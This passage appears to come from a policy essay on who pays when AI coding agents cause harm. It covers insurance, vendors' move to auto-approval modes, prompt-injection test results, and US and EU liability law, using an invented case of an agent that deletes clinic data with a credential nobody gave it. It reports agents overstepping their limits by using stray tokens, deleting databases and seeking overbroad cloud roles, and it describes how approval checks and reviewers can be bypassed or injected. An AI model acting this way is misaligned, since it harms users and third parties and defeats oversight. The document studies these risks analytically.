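| General liability | Injury to other people and damage to their property | A patient's injury may fall under the new AI exclusion |
| Cyber | Losses from security events, including business interruption | No attacker was involved, and the token was valid |
| Technology errors and omissions | Claims by clients over failures in a company's services | The policy may not cover mistakes made before a set date |
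| Dedicated AI cover | Named failures, such as errors by a model | The policy may be too narrow |

The cyber insurance claim might depend on whether the agent's use of the forgotten token counts as unauthorised access. Nobody gave the agent that token for the task, but the company had created it and left it where the agent could read it.

The claim under the errors and omissions policy could fail because of timing. David Halbreich, a Reed Smith lawyer who represents policyholders, explains in *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026) that such policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force. Some also exclude mistakes made before a "retroactive date". If the engineer left the token in the file before that date, the insurer could argue that the policy doesn't cover the mistake, even though the agent deleted the database last week.

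### What underwriters ask for

Underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, want to know how much authority an agent has. In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Quanyan Zhu (2026) argues that autonomy should directly affect the price of coverage because it changes how often losses occur and how large they are. The same model may be a modest risk when it drafts text under supervision and a much greater one inside a software development pipeline.

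*Vibe Coding and the Next Silent Cyber Risk* (Charpentier, 2026), an article for the Casualty Actuarial Society, suggests questions for companies that use coding agents. Can the agents run commands, call outside services or touch production code and customer data? Does the company keep prompts, model versions and approvals so that it can reconstruct what happened? Does a qualified person other than the one who prompted the tool review high-risk changes? Charpentier would accept looser controls for internal prototypes than for code that handles logins or payments.

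He is also wary of treating human approval as evidence of control. An insurer should ask whether the reviewer had the time, skill, authority and tools to challenge the agent. The tester study supports this caution, since people approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, and approval like that gives an insurer little protection.

Trout and colleagues add access settings, proof that the company can reverse changes, and records of how often reviewers overrule an agent. They also mention the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted material, reading private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. A coding agent with a developer's full access and an open network connection usually has all three.

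The enterprise is responsible for most of these measures, so insurance mainly enforces the enterprise's share of the duty. It affects vendors indirectly, if customers choose a product because its sandbox lowers their premiums. Insurance directly affects only those who buy it, and hobbyists are unlikely to.

Halbreich warns that statements about AI governance in an insurance application can become warranties, or binding promises, which the insurer can use to deny a claim. A company that writes "all our agents run in a sandbox" could lose its cover because one developer turned the sandbox off. This risk gives the company a strong reason to enforce the rule through central settings. But if it learns of the breach only after an accident, there may be nobody who can pay the clinics.

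### Many customers, one model

Insurance works best when losses are independent. A hypothetical insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $1 million, so it expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million. If they all have one cause, such as a flaw in a model that every company uses, the insurer pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer would need far more capital to survive the bad year.

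Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for more than 80% of the business market for access to models. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that this concentration was the only new problem for insurers among the hardest cases. The study relied on insurers' public statements, so it does not show which claims they would actually pay. According to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, the reinsurance broker reached a similar conclusion about flaws in widely used models.

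Losses need not be correlated across companies. Vendors offer several models, and many companies that build on them keep a second supplier ready. That helps during an outage but cannot restore a database that the first supplier's agent has deleted. Narrow credentials help more, because a flaw that makes every agent reckless can then do serious damage only at companies that left access open. The $20 example leaves out this benefit because it counts only the average loss.

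For now, insurers reduce their exposure with exclusions and low coverage limits. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits for dedicated AI policies at $50 million and recommend, for the time being, excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model. To collect from its insurer under such an exclusion, the booking company would have to argue that its own token caused the loss, but it would prefer to blame the model when the clinics complained. Without detailed logs, neither the insurer nor the clinics could easily show which explanation was right.

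The exclusion also leaves enterprises with the part of the risk they can least control. They can limit the damage from a faulty model, but only the vendor can test and correct it. This is a good economic reason for vendors to bear more of the cost of failures that affect many customers at once, provided they can pay. Trout and colleagues suggest that developers of the most advanced models could form a mutual insurer, which would give each a stake in the others' safety. They expect private insurers to cope with catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and governments to cover most of the cost beyond that.

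A government backstop would help victims whom no private insurer could afford to compensate. But a vendor that knows the government will pay for the worst accidents has less reason to prevent them, so the government would have to demand precautions, as insurers do.

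## Competition and the move to permissive autonomy modes

Insurers can ask for precautions, but vendors also have to keep customers who could switch to a rival's agent. Approval prompts annoy those customers every day, while most of them may never have a serious accident. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and Microsoft all added modes in which a model approves an agent's actions in the user's place. Competition may have pushed them to accept more risk, to replace prompts that few people read with something that works better, or both.

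### From prompts to automatic approval

Claude Code originally asked before every file write and shell command, a default that Anthropic called "purposefully conservative". Codex began with three presets, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026). The strictest let Codex read files but required it to ask before running anything not known to be safe, while the loosest let it work inside the project folder without asking. By August 2025 OpenAI had chosen a default close to the loosest preset. Codex edited files and ran commands in the working folder, and asked only before leaving that folder or using the network. OpenAI called this "a powerful default" in *Sandbox & approvals* (2025).

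Vendors also let users turn the prompts off altogether. Claude Code had a bypass mode, and Cursor called its version Run Everything. Codex's option is nicknamed "yolo" ("you only live once"). CodeNote's *Giving AI Coding CLIs Full Permission to Run Autonomously* reports that Gemini CLI had a mode with the same nickname, which users could not save as their default.

Some of the pressure to remove prompts came from users. In June 2025 one of them told Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, that clicking "Continue" in GitHub Copilot felt like a full-time job. Dohmke replied with the name of an experimental setting that approved everything (Visual Studio Magazine, *Quick Tip for Faster Vibe Coding with Agentic AI in VS Code*, 2025). On 9 March 2026 Microsoft added a menu to VS Code, its code editor, with Default Approvals, Bypass Approvals and a preview of Autopilot (Visual Studio Magazine,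 *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview*, 2026). In Autopilot, agents approve their own actions, retry after errors and continue until they finish the task, according to GitHub (2026).

Anthropic offered auto mode the same month. OpenAI added a similar mode, Auto-review, to Codex in late April, and Cursor released its own Auto-review on 29 May. A week earlier, Cursor had stopped offering new users its Ask Every Time mode, although Cursor's *Run Modes* explains how to get the same behaviour by leaving the list of approved commands empty.

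Google moved towards more review. According to Google, the version of Antigravity CLI (the successor to Gemini CLI) that it released in July by default pauses before writing a file and shows the user the changed lines.

The table gives each product's default according to its maker's documentation from September to November 2026.

| Product | Recent change | Current default | When the default asks the user |
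|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode, offered from March 2026 | Auto mode | After repeated blocks, or where the user has set a rule to ask |
| Codex | Auto-review, offered from April 2026 | Ask for approval | Before using the internet or leaving the workspace |
| Cursor | Auto-review, from 29 May 2026 | Auto-review | When the agent still wants to act after a block |
| Antigravity CLI | Review of file changes, from July 2026 | Request-review | Before writing a file |
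| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Assisted permissions, in which a model judges each action | Manual permissions | Before actions that the approval settings don't already allow |

Only Claude Code and Cursor have a model approve actions by default. The other three vary in how cautious they are. Codex runs most commands in its sandbox without anyone checking them. Antigravity CLI asks before changing a file, but its sandbox is off in the settings shown in Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*.

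OpenAI has reduced permission prompts and tightened the sandbox at about the same time. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company retired a Codex policy of asking users before running any command that could change anything. From version 0.150.0, Codex also blocks a file request when the sandbox's rules don't clearly allow or forbid it.

### How auto mode became Claude Code's default

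In March 2026 auto mode was a research preview for Anthropic's Team plan, and developers had to enable it before they could select it. Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments. The company said the mode was meant for people who already bypassed permissions, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. It called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviewed every action carefully.

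Five months later, on 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, making it the default for many of those careful reviewers too. Users who had already set another default kept it, though Anthropic asked some of them once whether they wanted to switch. The mode stayed optional on Enterprise plans and for customers who reach Claude through the API or another company's cloud, to give administrators time to review it. Anthropic planned to change those defaults in the following month, after notifying Enterprise administrators.

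The extension to most Claude apps, announced on 22 October, covered the Pro, Max and Team plans and was due to begin the following week. Anthropic again promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their organisations' default.

In Claude Code, the change now covers businesses as well. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions start terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan and cloud provider. Sessions still start in manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. If the invented booking company had used that configuration, by default its developer would have seen a prompt before the agent deleted the clinics' database.

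The interface also steers users towards autonomy. In manual mode, one of the answers to a prompt about a shell command is "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Cursor went further by pre-ticking a box on its approval prompt, so that approving one command also changed the user's mode. After a complaint in July, Cursor conceded in *Run mode not respected* that this "isn't clear enough on consent". OpenAI makes the change harder. According to its *Permission modes*, desktop app users must enable Auto-review in the settings before it appears in the menu.

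### How the modes check each action

Claude Code applies the user's rules first, so it blocks any command the user has forbidden, whatever the checking model would have decided. It then allows most reading, and most edits inside the project folder. It sends nearly everything else to the checking model. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores permission rules broad enough to allow any script, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.

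When the checking model blocks an action, the agent is told why and usually looks for a safer way to continue. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request. The default rules also block the agent from deleting a database or similar resource that it did not create and the user did not name, so they should have stopped the deletion in the invented case.

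Once the checking model has blocked too many actions, control returns to the user, and auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the action in the prompt. When an agent runs unattended, there is no user to prompt. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit on blocked actions. Now the agent keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't happen.

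Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. This may matter more than the missing permission prompts, since Yang and colleagues found that most out-of-scope actions in their tests broke limits that nobody had stated. A user can state a limit in the conversation, such as "don't push", and the checking model will treat it as a reason to block the action. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and this can remove the message that contained the limit. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that has to hold, which is good advice for the long sessions that auto mode makes possible.

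Codex's Auto-review handles only requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewing model also receives the output of earlier commands, which Anthropic withholds from its own reviewer. This output helps the model work out what an identifier refers to, but it also makes it easier for an attacker's hidden instructions to reach the model. Codex stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, which the reviewer checks again.

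Cursor runs approved commands immediately, puts others in a sandbox where possible and sends the rest to a checking model. When an action is blocked, Cursor prompts the user only if the agent decides to pursue it anyway. Copilot's Assisted permissions is the most conservative version because it prompts the user whenever the model does not approve an action.

### The commercial case

Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a shared codebase. Auto mode's other selling point is the ninefold increase in working time between interruptions that Vorwerck reported.

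The 25% figure may reflect who adopts auto mode rather than the mode's effect. The mode was still optional for those customers or had only just become their default, so the people using it had probably chosen it. They may already have submitted more pull requests than their colleagues, or may have work that suits long unattended runs. A count of pull requests also doesn't show how many were useful or how much time other people spent reviewing them.

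The second figure has less of a selection problem because it covers all use of Claude Code. But it mostly measures the change itself, since a mode that removes most prompts and discourages questions will lengthen the time between interruptions even if the agent gets no more done.

OpenAI has published a similar figure. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. In its example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, the agent found another way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

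Customers do value the difference. Kai Zhou at Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m., it worked until 5 a.m., and he had three pull requests by morning. He told Vorwerck that only auto mode made this possible. An agent in bypass mode could also have worked all night, but Nuro considered that too dangerous to allow.

Vendors also expect people to run more agents at once. According to dsebastien's *Antigravity CLI*, Google's reason for replacing Gemini CLI was that complex problems now call for several agents that divide the work. One person can't answer prompts from all of them and get much else done.

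### A race between two vendors

According to the race argument, vendors will offer more permissive products than they would like because each fears losing customers to the others. In this invented example, two vendors each choose whether to offer a cautious or a permissive product. The numbers represent profit, after allowing for the damage accidents do to both vendors' reputations.

| | Vendor B is cautious | Vendor B is permissive |
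|---|---|---|
| **Vendor A is cautious** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Vendor A is permissive** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Vendor A does better by being permissive whatever B does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if B is cautious, and 2 rather than 1 if B is permissive. B faces the same choice, so both end up permissive with 2 each, although both would have preferred to stay cautious and get 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither vendor is reckless or mistaken about the risk.

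Now suppose that the law makes every permissive vendor pay an expected 2 for the harm its product causes.

| | Vendor B is cautious | Vendor B is permissive |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor A is cautious** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 2 |
| **Vendor A is permissive** | A gets 2, B gets 1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Caution now has the higher payoff whatever the other vendor does, with 3 rather than 2 in one case and 1 rather than 0 in the other. Any expected cost above 1 would have the same effect, because being permissive never gains a vendor more than 1 before that cost is subtracted.

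Both vendors have to bear the cost of liability. If only A bears it, A becomes cautious and B stays permissive, so A gets 1 and B gets 4. That could happen if B operates outside the law's jurisdiction or has too little money to pay for the harm. A would then be worse off than with no liability, and many of its customers would have moved to the riskier product.

The history gives the race argument only partial support. Several vendors released similar modes within a few months, as a race would produce. But they also had similar models and impatient users, so they might have made the same choices without watching each other. Microsoft still makes manual approval the default, and Google made its default more cautious in July. OpenAI presented Auto-review as a safer default in April but still has Codex ask the user by default. These defaults are evidence against the simplest version of the argument,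 in which no vendor can stay cautious and remain competitive. However, these companies also offer more permissive settings, so the defaults may not reflect how experienced customers work.

### When automatic approval is the safer choice

Trębacz and colleagues dispute the example's assumption that the permissive product is more dangerous. They argue that constant prompts push users to remove the sandbox, approve commands they don't understand, or write rules that allow far too much. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One user's settings always allowed the agent to start another copy of Codex with all protections off.

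Anthropic saw similar behaviour among its customers. The share of active command-line users with a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. If prompts drive people to remove protections, a vendor that keeps its prompts for safety may make its product less safe.

The tester study supports this view, since the testers let through about 86% of the dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11%. But total harm also depends on how much work agents do. Agents in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to cause more harm overall, far more than a 25% rise in output would produce. The margin is much smaller for ambiguous requests. If auto mode missed 54% of dangerous commands, as in the tests by Yang and colleagues, and people still missed 86%, about 60% more attempts would cancel the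 benefit.

Safety can also attract customers. Chad Kunsman at Gusto preferred auto mode to bypass mode partly because auto mode protects against prompt injection. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced in June that companies could stop their developers from using bypass mode in Copilot, a feature that makes sense only if some buyers want less autonomy. Competition has also made one safeguard cheaper. Anthropic no longer charges individual and Team subscribers for the extra computing its check requires, and Cursor's check adds no cost either.

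Anthropic used safety as a selling point when it announced the new default. It commissioned a prompt injection evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each, against Claude Code and Codex. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as theft of sensitive data or financial fraud.

| Attacks that succeeded | Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex |
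|---|---|---|
| No checks (bypass mode or Full Access) | 0.09% on average | 19.03% |
| A model reviews actions (auto mode or Auto-review) | 0 of 720 | 5.83% |

The result reflects well on Anthropic's models but is weaker evidence about its approval mode. Auto-review cut successful attacks on Codex by more than two-thirds, while auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. Anthropic advises reading the results as a measurement of the underlying models. Trajectory Labs supplied the same browser connection for both products, so the test left out the protections in each company's own browser tools.

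Anthropic paid for the comparison and published it in a product announcement. But the attackers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, which if anything should have made the test harder for Anthropic. The ten runs of each scenario resemble each other, so the sample size is better counted as 72 scenarios than as 720 attempts. No successes in 72 independent scenarios would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 4%.

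The comparison is also out of date. It used the versions available on 17 July. Anthropic acknowledged that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the announcement, which could change the results. Anthropic has also updated Claude Code many times since then.

Even an accurate comparison covers only part of the risk. Vendors can easily test and advertise resistance to prompt injection, but buyers have a much harder time comparing how often agents delete the wrong database on their own initiative. Vendors may therefore compete on the kinds of safety that customers can see and neglect the rest. Cursor recommends Auto-review as the safest useful setup for most people, but its *Auto-review Run Mode* also tells users to treat the feature as a convenience, "not a security boundary".

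If automatic approval is safer than prompts, penalizing every vendor that offers it would do harm. Making vendors pay for the harm their agents cause, whichever mode they choose, would be better. A vendor whose checking model prevented accidents would then pay less than one that relied on tired users to review prompts, and a vendor that weakened its checks to win customers would pay more.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

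The most direct test would be a randomised trial in which a vendor assigns new users to manual prompts, auto mode, or auto mode inside a sandbox. The vendor could then count serious unwanted actions and changes that developers later had to reverse. These counts should be per completed task, because one session in auto mode may contain far more work than a session with prompts. The sandbox group matters because most published comparisons set automatic approval against approval by inattentive people, which is a weak baseline.

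Anthropic may already have the data for a rougher test. It changed the default for individuals and teams in August and for enterprises later, so it could compare how the rate of serious accidents changed in each group between those dates. Enterprises may have fewer accidents to begin with, but the comparison would still be valid if, without the change, the difference between the groups would have stayed about the same.

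The two views also lead to different predictions about vendors and their customers. If vendors are in a race, a vendor will loosen its checks soon after a rival does, even if those checks are no more accurate than before, and a vendor that refuses will lose customers. If safety attracts customers, checks will become more accurate as interruptions fall, and customers will leave a vendor whose agents cause serious accidents.

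Anyone can follow changes in defaults through release notes, but the vendors' published accuracy figures aren't comparable. OpenAI reports that Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions in an artificial test, while Anthropic's figure of 83% comes from 52 real ones. An independent organisation could run the same test on every major release of each product. A few releases would be enough to show whether vendors were reducing interruptions by weakening their checks.

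## Who is liable under present law and contracts

Comparable figures on each vendor's checks could also help a judge or jury who may have to decide whether a vendor took reasonable care. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few American precedents define who owes damages for a rogue agent or how careful its developer must be. For now, the answers come mostly from older rules about contracts, negligence and faulty products.

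To see how those rules work, suppose the database in the invented clinic case cannot be recovered. The booking company loses $500,000, the clinics lose a week's income, and one patient misses a treatment and becomes seriously ill.

### When the customer is the victim

The booking company has a contract with its vendor, so a court would start there. Software contracts commonly disclaim any promise that the product will work without errors. Many exclude compensation for lost profits, lost data and interrupted business, which together make up most of the company's loss. A cap then limits whatever is left. In terms published in 2024 and 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both capped their liability to business customers at about a year's fees. For individual subscribers, the cap was the greater of $100 or several months' payments.

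Contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to pay if an outsider sues the other party. Both companies promised to defend business customers against copyright claims, but that promise doesn't cover a deleted database. Customers usually promise in return to cover some claims arising from how they use the product.

Documentation can strengthen the vendor's position further. Warnings like those Anthropic and Cursor give users may not be part of the contract, but a vendor can use them to argue that the customer knew the risk.

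If the booking company pays $100 a month for each of ten developers, a cap of one year's fees limits its claim to $12,000. American courts generally enforce caps between businesses when the supplier was merely careless, but are much less willing to do so for deliberate harm. A large customer can sometimes negotiate a higher cap, but a ten-person company usually has to accept the standard terms.

The company might try to avoid the contract by suing in tort, the law of civil wrongs that don't depend on a contract. But the economic loss rule often bars tort claims for purely financial harm. For example, a factory owner can sue in tort if a faulty machine burns down the building, but usually only under the contract if the machine stops working and the factory loses orders. Courts reason that businesses can agree in advance how to divide financial losses.

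Deleted data is hard to classify as either purely financial loss or property damage. A database is more than a lost order, but it is intangible, and American courts have not settled whether losing one counts as property damage. A ruling that it does might not help the claimant much, because many liability caps also cover tort claims.

Comparative fault would reduce the claim again, because an injured party recovers less in proportion to its own carelessness. If a jury blamed the booking company for 70% of the loss, because of the token and the backups, the vendor's share would be $150,000, which the cap would still reduce to $12,000. In many states outside California, a claimant who bears more than half of the fault recovers nothing.

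A hobbyist whose agent deletes a folder of family photographs is hardly better off, because the liability cap is very low and American courts rarely award money for sentimental value. In practice, American customers bear nearly all of their own losses.

### When the victim is a stranger

A contract binds only the parties to it, and the sick patient has signed nothing, so the vendor cannot use its liability cap or disclaimer against the patient. The booking company and the vendor can agree which of them will reimburse the other, but the patient may still sue both.

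The usual claim would be negligence. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach was both the actual and the proximate cause of the injury, and that damages resulted. A cause is "proximate" if it is linked closely enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible.

The forgotten token and the unprotected backups make the booking company's breach fairly easy to show. Causation is harder to show, because the company could argue that the clinic should have kept a printed list of urgent appointments, or that the patient would have fallen ill anyway. Patients who only waited an extra week would probably recover nothing, because negligence requires actual harm and courts restrict claims for distress alone.

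The developer who started the session was also doing the company's work. Employers are liable for their employees' careless acts on the job, even if they did nothing wrong themselves. This often applies even when the employee broke a company rule, for example by installing an unapproved agent. The patient could sue the developer personally but would gain little, since the company is more likely to have money or insurance. California requires employers to cover most losses that employees incur directly through their work.

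It is harder to say whether the agent itself should count as a member of staff. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them, and that the law should treat them as such. A company is liable for its human employees' mistakes, he reasons, so excusing it when an AI does the same job would reward companies for replacing people. The conventional American view, set out in an influential 2006 summary of agency law, is that a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it.

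The two views give different results for a careful company. Under Schneier's rule, which treats the agent as an employee, the patient would only have to show that a person who did the same thing would have been careless. Deleting a volume without checking what it held would probably be enough. Under the conventional rule, which treats the agent as a tool, the patient has to show that a person or company made a mistake in choosing, configuring or supervising it. The booking company made several such mistakes, so it would probably lose either way. A company that limited its tokens' permissions and kept separate backups could lose under Schneier's rule but win under the conventional one.

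The claim against the vendor is less certain. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies have a legal duty to secure their models so they don't contribute to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they instruct the models to do. In the Accellion case, a court let consumers pursue a negligence claim against a software supplier they had never dealt with, but that was an early ruling about a data breach.

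If the vendor owes a duty, the patient could cite a more cautious rival, such as Codex with its default sandbox, as evidence of negligence. The vendor could reply with evidence like Anthropic's tester study. American courts generally don't accept repairs made after an accident, such as tighter defaults, as proof of earlier negligence.

#### Is software a product?

Under product liability, the patient would not have to prove that the vendor was careless. The maker of a defective product can owe compensation to bystanders as well as buyers, sometimes under strict liability. But American courts developed these rules for physical goods, and many have treated software as a service or as information instead.

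In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed, while distinguishing the app's design from the ideas in its output. A coding agent fits the product side of that distinction better than a chatbot does, because a deletion command deletes files rather than expressing an idea that a reader might reject. The ruling came before any trial and does not bind other courts.

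Even if the agent counts as a product, the patient has to show that it was defective. For a design defect, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A sandbox that left the network open would not have protected the clinics' database, so the patient would have a stronger argument by proposing a rule against using credentials that nobody supplied for the task. If auto mode already had that rule and its checking model failed to apply it, the dispute would be over how many such failures a reasonable design may allow.

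#### The clinics, and dividing the bill

The clinics have a contract with the booking company but not with the vendor. They can sue the booking company for breach of contract, subject to any liability cap in that contract. Their claim against the vendor would probably fail under the economic loss rule. Applying that rule in 2019, California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a large gas leak recover the income they lost when residents moved away, because the leak had not damaged the businesses' property.

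How much the patient can collect depends on how the state divides damages among defendants. Suppose the patient has $200,000 in medical costs and $100,000 in damages for pain, and a jury puts 70% of the fault on the booking company and 30% on the vendor. In California, each defendant is liable for all of the medical costs but only for its own share of the damages for pain. If the booking company goes bankrupt, the patient can still collect $230,000 from the vendor. In a state where each defendant owes only its own share of all damages, the patient would get $90,000.

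The patient could also sue the cloud provider that carried out the command, arguing that it should have made the deletion reversible. The operating system maker is the least likely to pay, since its software correctly passed on a valid request. That could change if it sold a sandbox for agents and the sandbox failed.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing, as a defence, that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. This applies equally to the model maker, the harness maker, the enterprise and the individual developer.

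The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in *Artificial intelligence* (2025) that it knew of no defendant who had won with this defence. As an example of an attempt, it cited a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had promised a passenger a discount that did not exist. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

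The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that companies could not present any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain. Under the final text, defendants can still raise every other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can present evidence that another person or entity was at fault.

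| Argument in the clinic case | Effect of section 1714.46 |
|---|---|
| "The agent chose to delete the volume, so we are not responsible." | Barred |
| "The deletion did not cause the patient's illness." | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| "Nobody could have foreseen that an agent would look for another token." | Allowed, but weak now that similar incidents are public |
| "The booking company left the token there." | Allowed, as evidence of another party's fault |
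| "The jury should put 40% of the fault on the model." | Probably barred, since a model is neither a person nor an entity |

The boundary can be unclear when a vendor argues that the agent's choice was so strange that it broke the chain of causation, which nearly restates the barred defence. Courts will have to decide how far to accept that argument. The question may rarely matter, because liability in negligence usually depends on whether the defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened.

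The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The section creates no new liability, and the committee's analysis stresses that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. A vendor that can no longer blame the model can still blame the customer, as AWS did after the Capital One breach. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that a nonprofit is already relying on the section in a suit against OpenAI.

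### The European Union's new product rules

Software is a product under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, while American courts are still divided on the question. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and older ones remain under the old law. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists AI systems and software as a service among the products covered, so hosting an agent on the vendor's servers should not exempt it. Because vendors update coding agents constantly, lawyers will probably argue over when an updated agent becomes a new product.

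An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, and its likely interaction with other products. A product is not defective merely because a better version came out later, so a vendor can improve its defaults without that alone proving the old ones defective.

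#### Who can claim, and for what

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for professional purposes, and the loss of data that is not used professionally.

These limits exclude the booking company, which is not a natural person and lost professional data, and they exclude the clinics' lost income for the same reason. The hobbyist with the deleted photographs and the patient who became ill can claim. A patient whose only complaint is that the clinic lost an appointment record cannot, because the clinic used that record professionally.

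A freelance programmer can claim as an individual, but the wording on property differs from the wording on data. If an agent ruined a laptop the programmer used for both work and games, the laptop would be covered because its use was not exclusively professional, but a folder of client code on it would not be.

The directive does not change data protection law, which may help patients more than the product rules do. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to protect personal data against accidental loss. If a breach of this duty harms a patient, the patient can seek compensation from the clinic or its suppliers, including for distress, but must prove the harm.

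#### Proof and defences

Patients rarely know how a coding agent works, and the directive makes it easier for them to prove a defect. A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose evidence, and if the vendor doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes one after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect is likely. The vendor can try to rebut each presumption.

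The vendor escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That would be hard for Anthropic to argue, because its incident log describes agents searching for other tokens. A manufacturer can normally also argue that a defect arose after the product left its hands, but not if the defect came from software, updates or missing safety updates within its control.

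A customer's mistakes help the vendor less than they would in the United States. If a defective agent and the booking company's token together caused the patient's illness, the vendor must still pay the patient in full, and can then try to recover part of the money from the booking company under national law. The injured person's own fault can reduce a claim or defeat it, so a hobbyist who lost photographs in bypass mode might get little or nothing. No contract can limit the vendor's liability to the injured person, so a $100 cap has no effect on a claim of this kind.

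The directive also counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, so a business that builds its own harness on a rented model could be liable as one. The booking company is a manufacturer in any case because it sells software to clinics. The patient could argue that a booking system is defective if it lets one token erase it and its backups. If the agent and the booking system were both defective, the patient could demand the full amount from either company.

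Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The exemption probably protects Aider's volunteers but not OpenAI, which publishes Codex's code as part of its business. A manufacturer outside the EU is still liable, and so is the importer or representative that brings its product in.

### Secure defaults under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer than any other law here to imposing a duty to contain agents. It applies to hardware and software products, including operating systems, and puts its main duties on manufacturers. Based on a risk assessment, they must sell their products with "a secure by default configuration", unless they have agreed otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product.

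Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025) reproduces the full list of required properties, several of which describe containment fairly well. Products must limit their attack surfaces, reduce the impact of incidents, and record access to data and changes to it. They must also protect data, commands and programs from any modification "not authorised by the user", which includes an agent deleting a database without permission.

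CISA's guidance on secure design was about malicious actors, but the Act's definition of a cyber threat includes any event that could damage a system, which seems broad enough to cover accidents. But the Act requires security appropriate to the risks and doesn't mention sandboxes for coding agents, so it leaves open whether auto mode counts as a secure default.

Most of the duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, including the rule on defaults, apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from these duties unless their makers substantially modify them afterwards. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (European Commission, July 2026) confirmed both dates and gave non-binding advice on what counts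 as a substantial modification. According to Digital Policy Alert, a provision aligning the EU's AI Act with the Cyber Resilience Act has applied since 2 August 2026.

A company that breaks the main security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine does not go to victims, but under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. From December 2027, an insecure default could therefore lead to a fine and make an injured patient's claim much easier to prove.

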